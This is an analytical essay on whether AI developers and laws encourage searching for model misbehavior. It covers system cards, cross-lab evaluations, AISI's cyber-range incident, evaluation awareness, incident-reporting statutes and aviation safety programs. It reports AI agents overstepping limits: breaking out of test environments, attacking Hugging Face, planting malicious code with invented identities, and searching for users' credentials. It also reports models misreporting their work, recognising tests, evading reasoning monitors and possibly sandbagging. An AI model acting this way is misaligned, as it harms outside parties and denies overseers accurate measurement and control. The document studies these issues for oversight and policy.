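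OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", but the alignment chapter of the September card for GPT-6 Astra does not. Unless OpenAI renamed an older test, it published an additional test for deception soon after a finding of deception had stopped one of its launches. This is weak evidence against the claim that developers respond to penalties by looking less for misbehavior.

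### What OpenAI gained by finding the faults first

If OpenAI had skipped the tests, it would have released the model in October and customers would have found its faults. In the first section's inequality, searching is worthwhile if d(B + qG − F) exceeds the cost of the search. F is the delay and bad press that follow a bad test result, and G is the penalty if customers discover the fault. G would probably have been large, because customers could have suffered real losses and OpenAI might have had to withdraw a model they had come to depend on.

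Release also raises q, the chance that outsiders discover the fault. In the first section's example, the bracketed expression is positive when q exceeds 0.35. A self-interested developer therefore has more reason to test for faults that customers will probably notice than for ones they will probably miss.

The two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra differ in how likely customers are to notice them. A customer whose agent uses an outside service without permission may see an unexpected charge or an odd log entry, but one who gets a false account of the agent's work may never check it. OpenAI tested for both faults, and Jain gave both as reasons for the decision, which suggests that the company wasn't thinking only about what customers would catch.

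Some models must now pass tests before their own developers may use them. OpenAI says it put a "blocking alignment evaluation process" in place before internal use of GPT-6 Astra. Such a requirement forces the company to act on bad results, but it also makes a bad result more damaging to the company, which raises F. If the people who need the model also design the test or set the pass mark, they have a reason to make it easier to pass. Outsiders can see that a company shelved a model, but they can't see that it never wrote a harder test.

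### Two companies test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal alignment tests on the other's public models. This changes the incentive to look for misbehavior, because the company running the tests isn't penalized for what it finds. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models.

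They ran the same tests on four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) and on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the largest part, an agent based on Claude invented situations and played the other party in long conversations with each model. Claude Opus 4 then scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, without seeing which model it was judging except in rare cases where a model identified itself.

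The ranking depended on the behavior:

- **Helping with misuse:** GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude Opus 4 to give detailed help with clearly harmful requests. A simple direct request was usually enough, but testers sometimes had to retry or offer a flimsy excuse.
- **Refusing harmless requests:** o3 did this most, with high scores in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.
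- **Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without instructions:** every model did this occasionally, and Claude Opus 4 did it most often, by a modest margin.

Overall, Bowman and colleagues judged o3 to be at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models. This finding is more credible because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise a competitor's model.

They also warned that the absolute scores were "not meaningful", because they depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. But clear gaps between models generally reflected real differences in behavior. Running the same test on every model can therefore support a ranking even when the rates are a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

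Even the ranking was rough, because the conditions weren't fully equal. The Claude models ran without extended thinking, a mode in which they reason at length before answering, while o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models. Anthropic left out tests that require reading a model's private reasoning, which it couldn't see for OpenAI's models, and its staff knew Claude models better than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues didn't attempt precise comparisons. They are also inconsistent about o4-mini, which their opening summary groups with o3 but a later passage lists among the models that were worse on many measures.

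### Nineteen unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

AISI, a government body with no model of its own to sell, ran a more equal comparison in July 2026. It wanted to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing hacking ability, and hadn't set out to measure misbehavior. It ran seven models on them 122 times in total, with internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off.

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, so every model got the same kind of search. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press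 the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

The 19 actions were not spread evenly across the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such actions and every run were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But the runs weren't independent. One agent publicly posted instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI says most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. So the nine runs are weaker evidence than nine separate decisions to break the rules would be.

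In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. If Mythos 5 happened to get more of these prompts, that would explain part of the gap. AISI found that some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions, so the misconfiguration can't explain all of this behavior.

AISI had also only partly defined which actions were "unsanctioned". According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the open internet. Every model faced this ambiguity, so it affects the rates of unsanctioned behavior more than the comparison between models.

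### When a clean result means a weak test

The five other models in AISI's tests showed no unsanctioned actions, but they shared only 44 runs, or about nine each if AISI divided them evenly. A model as prone to unsanctioned actions as Mythos 5 would take none in nine independent runs about 12% of the time. More runs would reduce that chance and lower the highest rate of misbehavior that is still plausible for a model with a clean record.

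More runs don't help if the scenario never gives the model a reason to misbehave. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as its models had shown in the four break-ins. The audits had found some misbehavior, which Anthropic published as milder cases of the same two problems, biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude Fable 5 had justified taking part in price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer's running programs to look for users' passwords and other credentials.

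It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The break-ins happened during hacking tests that Anthropic regularly ran before release, so those tests had already provoked the behavior, but the company recognized it only after going back through the transcripts.

Anthropic has since added tests for this behavior. One is a misconfigured capture-the-flag task whose only solution lies outside the stated limits. In others, the model can't finish without probing or breaking the boundary of its test environment. Anthropic also built a scenario from parts of the attack on Hugging Face. Tasks like these should be more likely than ordinary ones to reveal the behavior, because a model that can succeed within the rules has no need to break them. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break limits.

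In the capture-the-flag test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic thinks changes to its training explain some of the improvement. It found that adding training environments aimed at alignment reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training.

The drop from 80% to 30% probably reflects a real difference, since Anthropic gave the models the same test. But Anthropic modeled that test on an incident involving Mythos 5, so it was bound to expose that model's weaknesses. The newer models might do worse in situations nobody has built yet. Neither rate estimates how often the models would do harm in ordinary work, where few tasks require a break-in.

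Mythos 5 was just as likely to act this way before Anthropic built the test, but a company that ran only its original audits would have had no such number on its record.

### When a model recognizes the test

Some models behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them, a tendency researchers call evaluation awareness. It can make an unchanged test less sensitive. Suppose a model breaks rules in 10% of real jobs but behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test, which it does 80% of the time. Testers will measure a rate of 2%. If its successor breaks rules just as often in real jobs but recognizes 95% of tests, they will measure 0.5% and may conclude that misbehavior has fallen by three-quarters.

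OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-6 Astra card that evaluation awareness limits what the alignment results can show. In the summary that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. It also found that the newer model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model can recognize a test without writing that down, so searching its reasoning may miss some cases.

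Signs of awareness don't prove that a model would have acted differently if it had thought the situation was real. To find out, testers have to change what the model believes and see whether its behavior changes. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5 after the break-ins, and stronger evidence that the internet was real made almost no difference to how often the model went ahead. But when researchers questioned the model afterward, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

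Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped if the target had been real, in which case the 30% rate overstates the harm they would do outside a test. But Mythos 5 had said the same about a real environment. A model that tends to conclude it is in a simulation whenever that would justify continuing could do the same harm outside a test.

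Awareness of being tested may also distort tests of ability, if a model deliberately underperforms. Thezvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of this, partly because OpenAI's own tests showed little progress on biological threats while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. That is possible, but the evaluators used different tests, and their results can differ even when a model isn't deliberately underperforming.

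OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it scored worse than its predecessor, and later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Such comparisons are fair only if awareness of being tested affects both models' scores equally. If GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes more of the tests and behaves better when it does, it could behave worse than GPT-6 Astra in real use despite similar scores.

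## Incident-reporting laws that do not require a search

No law required Anthropic to reread its old transcripts in July 2026. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules on what a developer must do once it finds a serious incident. The three states let the developer decide how hard to look for incidents, while the EU asks for somewhat more.

### The four sets of rules

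The state laws apply to frontier developers, companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fines for failing to report an incident apply only to large ones, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The texts are California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final version of the RAISE Act, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident" and define it as any of four events:

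- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
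- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets specific deadlines.

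| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Reportable events | The four above | The four above | The four above | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches |
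| What starts the clock | "Discovering" the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it occurred | Under the code, becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
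| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Exempt from public-records requests | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Testing and monitoring | Large developers must follow their own published framework | Same as California | Same, from 2028 | Developers must evaluate models and track incidents |
| Independent audit | None | None | Annual from 2028, but not of incident reports | No general annual audit; the code calls for outside evaluation in some cases |

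All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code also requires developers to send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology.

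Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard, because developers operate their models nationwide.

### When the clock starts

Suppose a reportable incident happens on January 5, 2027, but nobody recognizes it until an engineer first reads the transcript on April 1. The developer must report it by April 4 in New York and Illinois and by April 16 in California. If nobody ever reads the transcript, the developer has no deadline in any of the three states.

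The laws' wording matters more once someone has seen something strange. A developer could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident under California's law until its staff have finished analyzing what happened, which could take months. Anthropic took from July to September to work out that its models' own reasoning was a large part of the problem. In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins as soon as the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, so it can't get more time by delaying the end of its analysis. But the developer must still have learned those facts, and it won't learn them from transcripts that nobody reads.

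Lawmakers could have chosen a stricter trigger. Under US health privacy rules, a data breach counts as discovered on the first day the organization would have known about it by exercising reasonable diligence, so an organization that failed to look can miss the reporting deadline. None of the three state AI laws has a similar clause.

The fines are for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. A developer that finds a critical safety incident and reports it on time pays no fine under the reporting rules, and one that never looks has nothing to report. Only a developer that finds an incident and doesn't report it risks a fine, which is at most 0.2% of revenue for a first violation by a company with $500 million in revenue.

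Reporting can still bring unwelcome attention. In Illinois, developers must send reports to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the law's main civil penalties. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and New York's to an office in the Department of Financial Services, although both offices may pass them on. The exemptions from public-records requests should reduce bad press, and each state will publish only anonymous totals. If California's first annual report, due on January 1, 2027, lists no incidents, readers won't know whether none occurred or nobody found any.

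### What the laws require developers to do before an incident

The states do require a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses internally, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer can be fined for not following it. This is close to a duty to search, but the developer decides what to commit to. If it commits to monitoring every internal run, it can be fined for skipping some, a risk it avoids by committing only to investigate complaints. A cautious legal department therefore has a reason to promise little.

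Earlier versions of two of the laws would have required closer checks on developers' work. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor first signed required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to undergo an independent audit every year, according to National Law Review. The final text requires neither. The amendment also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In California, a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The 2030 start was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the legislature dropped the audits before passing the bill.

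Illinois kept the audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in it and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law on the framework and risk assessments, but the duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor could therefore notice that a developer broke a promise to review its transcripts, but would have little basis to object if the developer never made that promise. The law is also inconsistent, because it lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule only if that rule requires audits of incident reporting, which Illinois's own audit clause leaves out.

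The EU rules go further by requiring developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them to identify and reduce systemic risks, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center. CSET describes the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard for managing those risks. A developer that follows the code must also give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before placing the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the European Commission considers it essential that developers track relevant information continuously, before any serious incident occurs.

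The tracking methods that the Future of Life Institute lists mostly involve learning of incidents from outsiders. Developers must monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other companies a clear way to report problems. These methods would have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which the victim announced, but not Anthropic's incidents, because the victims the company had contacted hadn't noticed them.

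### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) apply the states' shared definition to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. Only California's law was in force at the time.

Three of the four categories do not apply because they require actual harm, and nobody died, was injured or lost close to $1 billion. The remaining category, deception, has several elements.

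**Deceiving the developer to get around its controls.** The agents got around OpenAI's controls by leaving a test environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Arnold and Llerena think they may also have used deception, since they tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen information. But the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task. Breaking out of a test environment isn't deceptive in itself, and public accounts at the time didn't say whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

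**Outside a test designed to elicit this behavior.** Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met. The attack happened during a test, but OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking ability in a sealed environment, and they found no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company.

Arnold and Llerena think a materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest element to establish. The attack showed that the agents could hack without human direction, but most improvements in AI ability increase the potential for harm in some way. Limited financial damage is also far from 50 deaths. A state official could answer that the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and that this attack involved both. The dispute would then be about whether the attack made harm on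 the required scale more likely.

OpenAI would have no duty to report if even one of these elements were not met. Anthropic's four break-ins seem even less likely to qualify, because there is little sign that the models deceived Anthropic. The EU code may fit such cases better. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, although it is unclear how officials would apply it to an attack by an unreleased model during an internal test.

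Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer has to understand an incident well before it can tell whether the law applies. It must work out whether the model was deceptive and what its behavior implies about future catastrophes, but governments require incident reports in order to learn such things. A developer that stops investigating early may never have enough facts to form the reasonable belief that starts the reporting period in New York and Illinois.

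Even for a reportable incident, the developer need only give the date, explain why the incident qualifies and describe it in a "short and plain statement". Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face attack that such a report could leave unanswered, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI could answer the last question reliably only if it had searched for earlier incidents.

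They would require developers to report unexpected behavior, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and failures of safety or security, even if nobody has been harmed. This would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably Anthropic's break-ins. Developers would also have to report far more of what they find when they search, which could discourage searching if each report had bad consequences for them. Arnold and Llerena think the wider scope is reasonable as long as reports are quick and easy to file.

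### A duty that depends on an assessment

Some reporting duties begin when a developer assesses a risk, whether or not an incident has happened. Arnold and Llerena argue that if the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the developer has an incentive to skip it or do it less rigorously.

The three states come close to this design. A large developer must regularly send officials a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The word "any" covers assessments the developer has carried out, and the laws don't specify how many it must do or how thorough they must be. A developer that runs ten tests and finds two worrying results therefore has to submit a worse summary than one that runs a single easy test and finds nothing.

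The framework limits how far a developer can take this, because it must describe how the developer assesses risk from internal use. A developer that promises an assessment and doesn't carry it out breaks the law, but it can comply by promising an assessment of a few pages and completing it. Arnold and Llerena's argument therefore applies more strongly to weak assessments than to skipped ones.

They suggest that governments could also let companies submit anonymous, aggregated reports, so that nobody is punished for finding problems. They note that companies that volunteer information can currently expect more scrutiny than those that cooperate less.

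### Why forcing disclosure can reduce testing

*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) analyzes this problem for a seller who can test a product's quality before selling it. It shows that a law forcing the seller to reveal any test results can lead the seller not to test, even though the seller would have tested and revealed the results without the law.

A simplified version of their argument uses an imaginary market in which half the AI systems have a serious fault. Buyers will pay 10 for a system they know is sound, 2 for one they know is faulty, and 6 for one that nobody has tested. A test costs 1 and is always right.

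Suppose first that the law requires developers to publish every test result, and that buyers trust developers to obey it. Buyers then conclude that a developer that publishes nothing has not tested, and they pay it 6. A developer that tests gets 10 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 6. The test costs 1, leaving the developer with 5, so it does better not to test.

Now suppose disclosure is optional. If buyers still paid 6 for systems without published results, a developer could test, publish good results and hide bad ones. It would get 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 7 after the cost of the test. Every developer would therefore test. Buyers would realize that developers with good results publish them, so any system without a published result must be faulty, and its price would fall to 2, a process economists call unraveling.

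| | Disclosure required | Disclosure optional |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a system with no published result | 6 | 2 |
| Developer's average return if it tests | 5 | 5 |
| Developer's return if it doesn't test | 6 | 2 |
| Result | Nobody tests | Everyone tests, and buyers can identify the faulty systems |

The developer earns more under mandatory disclosure, because the law gives others reason to believe it when it says it doesn't know of a problem. When disclosure is optional, an honest developer that hasn't tested can't prove that it isn't hiding a bad result.

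Unraveling is less complete if some developers can't test. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) studied markets in which a firm with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one that has no information. Suppose 50 of the 100 developers in the example can't test. If disclosure is optional, the other 50 test, and the 25 that find faults say nothing. Buyers then see 75 systems with no disclosed results, worth an average of (50 × 6 + 25 × 2) ÷ 75 ≈ 4.7 each. A developer that can test earns about 6.3 on average if it does and 4.7 if it doesn't.

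Buyers now learn which 25 systems are sound, but they pay 4.7 for faulty systems worth 2. If disclosure were required, developers wouldn't hide faults, but they wouldn't test for them either. Polinsky and Shavell found the same trade-off. Mandatory disclosure is better given the information firms already have, but voluntary disclosure leads them to gather more, so either rule can be better for society overall.

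They also found that the answer depends on who pays for harm. The trade-off exists when firms aren't liable or are liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes however careful it was. It then gains nothing by hiding a risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect.

### Which assumptions matter for AI

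The example treats a system's quality as fixed, but AI developers can often repair the faults they find. Suppose a repair costs 2 and makes a faulty system worth 10. Even under mandatory disclosure, testing then brings 10 half the time and 8 the other half. The average is 9, or 8 after the cost of the test, so the developer tests because it would get only 6 otherwise. If buyers distrust a system with a published fault and pay only 5 for it after the repair, the return from testing falls to 5.5, and the developer again chooses not to test.

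The example also assumes that buyers suffer the harm and lower their offers because of it. Hugging Face, which suffered the break-in, was not a buyer in this sense. If a fault mostly hurts outsiders, buyers might pay 9 for a faulty system. Testing could then raise a developer's average price by no more than 0.5, which is less than the cost of the test. Nobody would test under either rule, even if buyers were suspicious of developers who disclosed nothing.

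Buyers may also fail to infer that a developer who doesn't report test results may be hiding bad ones. Someone choosing a coding assistant may not know which alignment tests exist, so may not notice when one is missing. Optional disclosure then loses much of its advantage, since a developer can withhold bad results without having to charge less.

Both papers analyze results that buyers can see, so they fit the summaries of risk assessments that the states require large developers to publish when they release an AI model. They fit critical safety incident reports less well, because those go to officials in confidence and affect sales only if the information gets out. Both papers are also theoretical. They show that a disclosure rule can reduce testing, but they don't measure whether any rule has done so.

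A law that required the test as well as the disclosure would prevent the outcome in which nobody tests. In the example, each developer would earn 5 and buyers would know which systems were faulty. But lawmakers would have to specify a good enough test, which is much harder for AI than for the imaginary product.

### Untested, or tested and withheld?

In the simple example, outsiders can interpret a developer's silence because they know the rules and trust developers to obey them. With real AI systems, they often can't tell whether a developer skipped a test or hid the result. For example, the alignment chapter of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card had no section on blocker deception. A customer who noticed this couldn't tell whether OpenAI hadn't yet run that test, had run it under another name, or had left out the result.

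The state laws require large developers to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they conduct under their frameworks. If a framework promises a particular test and the system card doesn't mention it, a careful reader can notice the omission. But if a developer runs extra tests that its framework doesn't mention, it can generally keep the results private as long as it doesn't make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. When a developer doesn't mention an extra test, readers therefore can't tell whether it skipped the test or withheld the results, as in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

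Officials have more ways to find out than customers do. Unlike New York's law, the California and Illinois laws protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a violation or a serious danger. Such an employee can reveal a withheld result. If the developer never ran the test, the employee has no result to reveal but could still report that the developer had broken its framework. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will have access to internal materials, but they will work for one state and check one section of its law.

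The European Commission can find out more directly. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information from developers and access to their models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). With that access, it can have someone run the missing test and learn whether the model misbehaves in it, even if it remains unclear whether the developer already knew.

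### Written findings in court

A developer that writes down a fault creates evidence. If the fault later harms someone, the victim's lawyers can demand the company's test results and use them to show that it knew of the danger. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests, which had shown that the car's fuel system was vulnerable in rear-end collisions.

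The state AI laws do little to reduce this risk. They exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but their reporting rules don't stop a plaintiff from asking the developer for its copy of a report or for the investigation behind it. The New York and Illinois laws give private individuals no right to sue over violations, but victims can still bring ordinary claims for harm. According to act legal, reporting an incident in the EU is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes filing safer, though the facts in the report may still help a plaintiff.

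Companies sometimes have lawyers direct an investigation so that attorney-client privilege covers communications about it. But privilege generally doesn't protect the underlying facts, and it can make findings harder to share with the engineers who need to fix the problem.

Not looking is legally risky too. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said that manufacturers have a duty to test their products in proportion to the danger. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a company can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact it believes is highly likely to be true. Courts might not apply either rule to AI in the same way, and a developer that never considered a risk doesn't meet the *Global-Tech* test. But a developer would be in a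 weak position if its staff proposed a search and its managers refused for fear of the results.

Other companies' disclosures also make ignorance harder to defend. By the end of September 2026, the public knew that models from four developers had broken into outside systems during tests involving one vendor. A developer that still hasn't checked whether its own test environments are connected to the internet would struggle to call the danger unforeseeable.

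The threat of liability for not looking works only if someone eventually discovers the harm. In the first section's example, outsiders had a 10% chance of finding an incident, and the penalty for being caught had to rise from 20 to more than 70 before searching became the developer's better choice. A court might well award that much after a death or a major break-in. It is much less likely to do so when a model misleads a customer about its work, which the customer may never discover.

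A developer that keeps transcripts without reading them takes a risk, because a plaintiff may obtain them in a lawsuit and use an AI system to search them. The developer would then face the evidence without having had the chance to fix the fault. It could avoid this by reading the transcripts first or by deleting them. None of the three state laws requires developers to keep transcripts of ordinary runs, and the duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit generally begins only when the company can reasonably expect one. A developer that deleted its transcripts after 90 days could not have found an incident like Anthropic's January break-in by searching in August.

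## Airlines and environmental law: rules that protect or reward those who search

A developer that reads its old transcripts may find evidence that others can use against it. Airlines faced a similar problem when they began to analyze the data their aircraft record in flight. The data could show that a crew had broken a rule on a flight nobody had complained about, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, could then punish the crew or the airline. The FAA has promised not to use such data for enforcement in most cases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) instead reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations.

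### Reporting what a pilot already knows

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic control instruction and descended too early. Six weeks before, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

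The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976 to collect such near misses. NASA runs it, because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how it works:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report.
2. NASA staff check whether it describes a crime or an accident. If so, they pass it to the authorities with the reporter's name still on it.
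3. Otherwise, they return the part of the form that identifies the reporter, stamped with the time, and keep no copy.
4. They remove any other identifying details, warn the FAA and others about urgent hazards, and publish their findings.

Federal regulations bar the FAA from using these reports in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents. According to NASA, its analysts can't also work for the FAA or an airline, which keeps them independent.

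The stamped receipt gives the reporter further protection. Even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source and formally finds that the pilot broke a rule, it will impose no fine or suspension if the pilot can prove that they reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA has found no other violation by the pilot in the previous five years.

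NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) includes a report from a pilot whose search and rescue drone team had given a demonstration at a conference. Back home, the pilot reread the team's flight authorization and saw that it covered only their own county. The demonstration had gone well, and the authorities might never have learned that it was illegal.

ASRS thus encourages people to record and disclose events they know about. It does much less to help them detect events, because a pilot who never notices flying at the wrong altitude has nothing to report.

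### Finding what nobody reported

Airlines with a Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) program search for unnoticed events by routinely analyzing data from ordinary flights, including those that seemed to go well. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) describes the process.

Recorders on the aircraft store measurements such as speed, altitude and angle, typically once a second. Some record more than 2,000 different measurements. The airline runs the data through software that finds events, which are moments when a measurement passed a limit the airline had set. For example, the software might flag every flight on which the aircraft rolled more than 45 degrees, and treat a roll of 60 degrees as more serious.

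A team from the airline and its pilots' union then checks whether each event was real. For example, an aircraft may appear to be off course when it was only switching to a parallel runway. If the team needs more information, a "gatekeeper", usually a pilot chosen by the union, can identify the crew for a limited time and talk to them. The airline then corrects the problem, perhaps by changing its training or procedures, and checks later data to see whether the change worked.

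FOQA software can examine every flight by aircraft that carry the equipment, so the airline can calculate events per flight.

| | ASRS | FOQA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | People who noticed something | Recorders on aircraft |
| Who gets the details | NASA | The airline |
| What the FAA gets | Reports without names | Combined statistics |
| Whom it protects | The person who reports | The airline and its employees |
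| Exceptions | Crimes and accidents; the waiver of penalties also excludes deliberate violations | Crimes and deliberate acts |

### What the flight-data rule protects

The FAA began a FOQA trial in 1995. Airlines and pilots' associations supported it but said they would stop taking part unless the FAA wrote protection from enforcement into its regulations, according to the FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001). In 2000, Congress told the agency to propose such a rule.

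The FAA's first proposal would have banned the use of FOQA data to punish airlines or crews but allowed it in "remedial" enforcement, meant to correct a problem. Most commenters objected strongly, and the FAA dropped the exception for remedial enforcement. Under the final rule, 14 CFR 13.401, the agency will not use data from an approved program in any enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

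To qualify, an airline needs an FAA-approved plan for collecting and analyzing the data, correcting problems, and reporting the corrections and combined statistics to the FAA. An airline can run a program without approval, but the rule won't protect it.

The protection doesn't stop the FAA from acting on evidence from other sources or using an airline's statistics to decide where to send inspectors. If the statistics show many steep descents at one airport, inspectors can watch landings there, and the FAA can penalize violations they see. An airline's search can therefore lead indirectly to a penalty.

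The FAA can also withdraw its approval if an airline fails to fix safety problems in its data or continues a pattern of violations after a warning. The airline then loses protection for new data, but the FAA still can't use the earlier data. This gives the airline a reason to keep fixing the problems it finds without punishing it for past searches.

Airlines also worried about publicity. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) exempts from public disclosure the information that the agency receives from approved programs. The enforcement rule binds only the FAA, so it doesn't prevent passengers from suing.

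### Did protection lead airlines to search more?

Twelve operators, nearly all of them major airlines, had FOQA programs when the FAA issued its rule in 2001. By January 2011, 33 of 94 airlines had them, according to the FAA's *Voluntary Safety Programs* (2011). The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) Program* reports 57 operators in 2026, with 4 more awaiting approval, but that count may include kinds of operator that the 2011 count left out.

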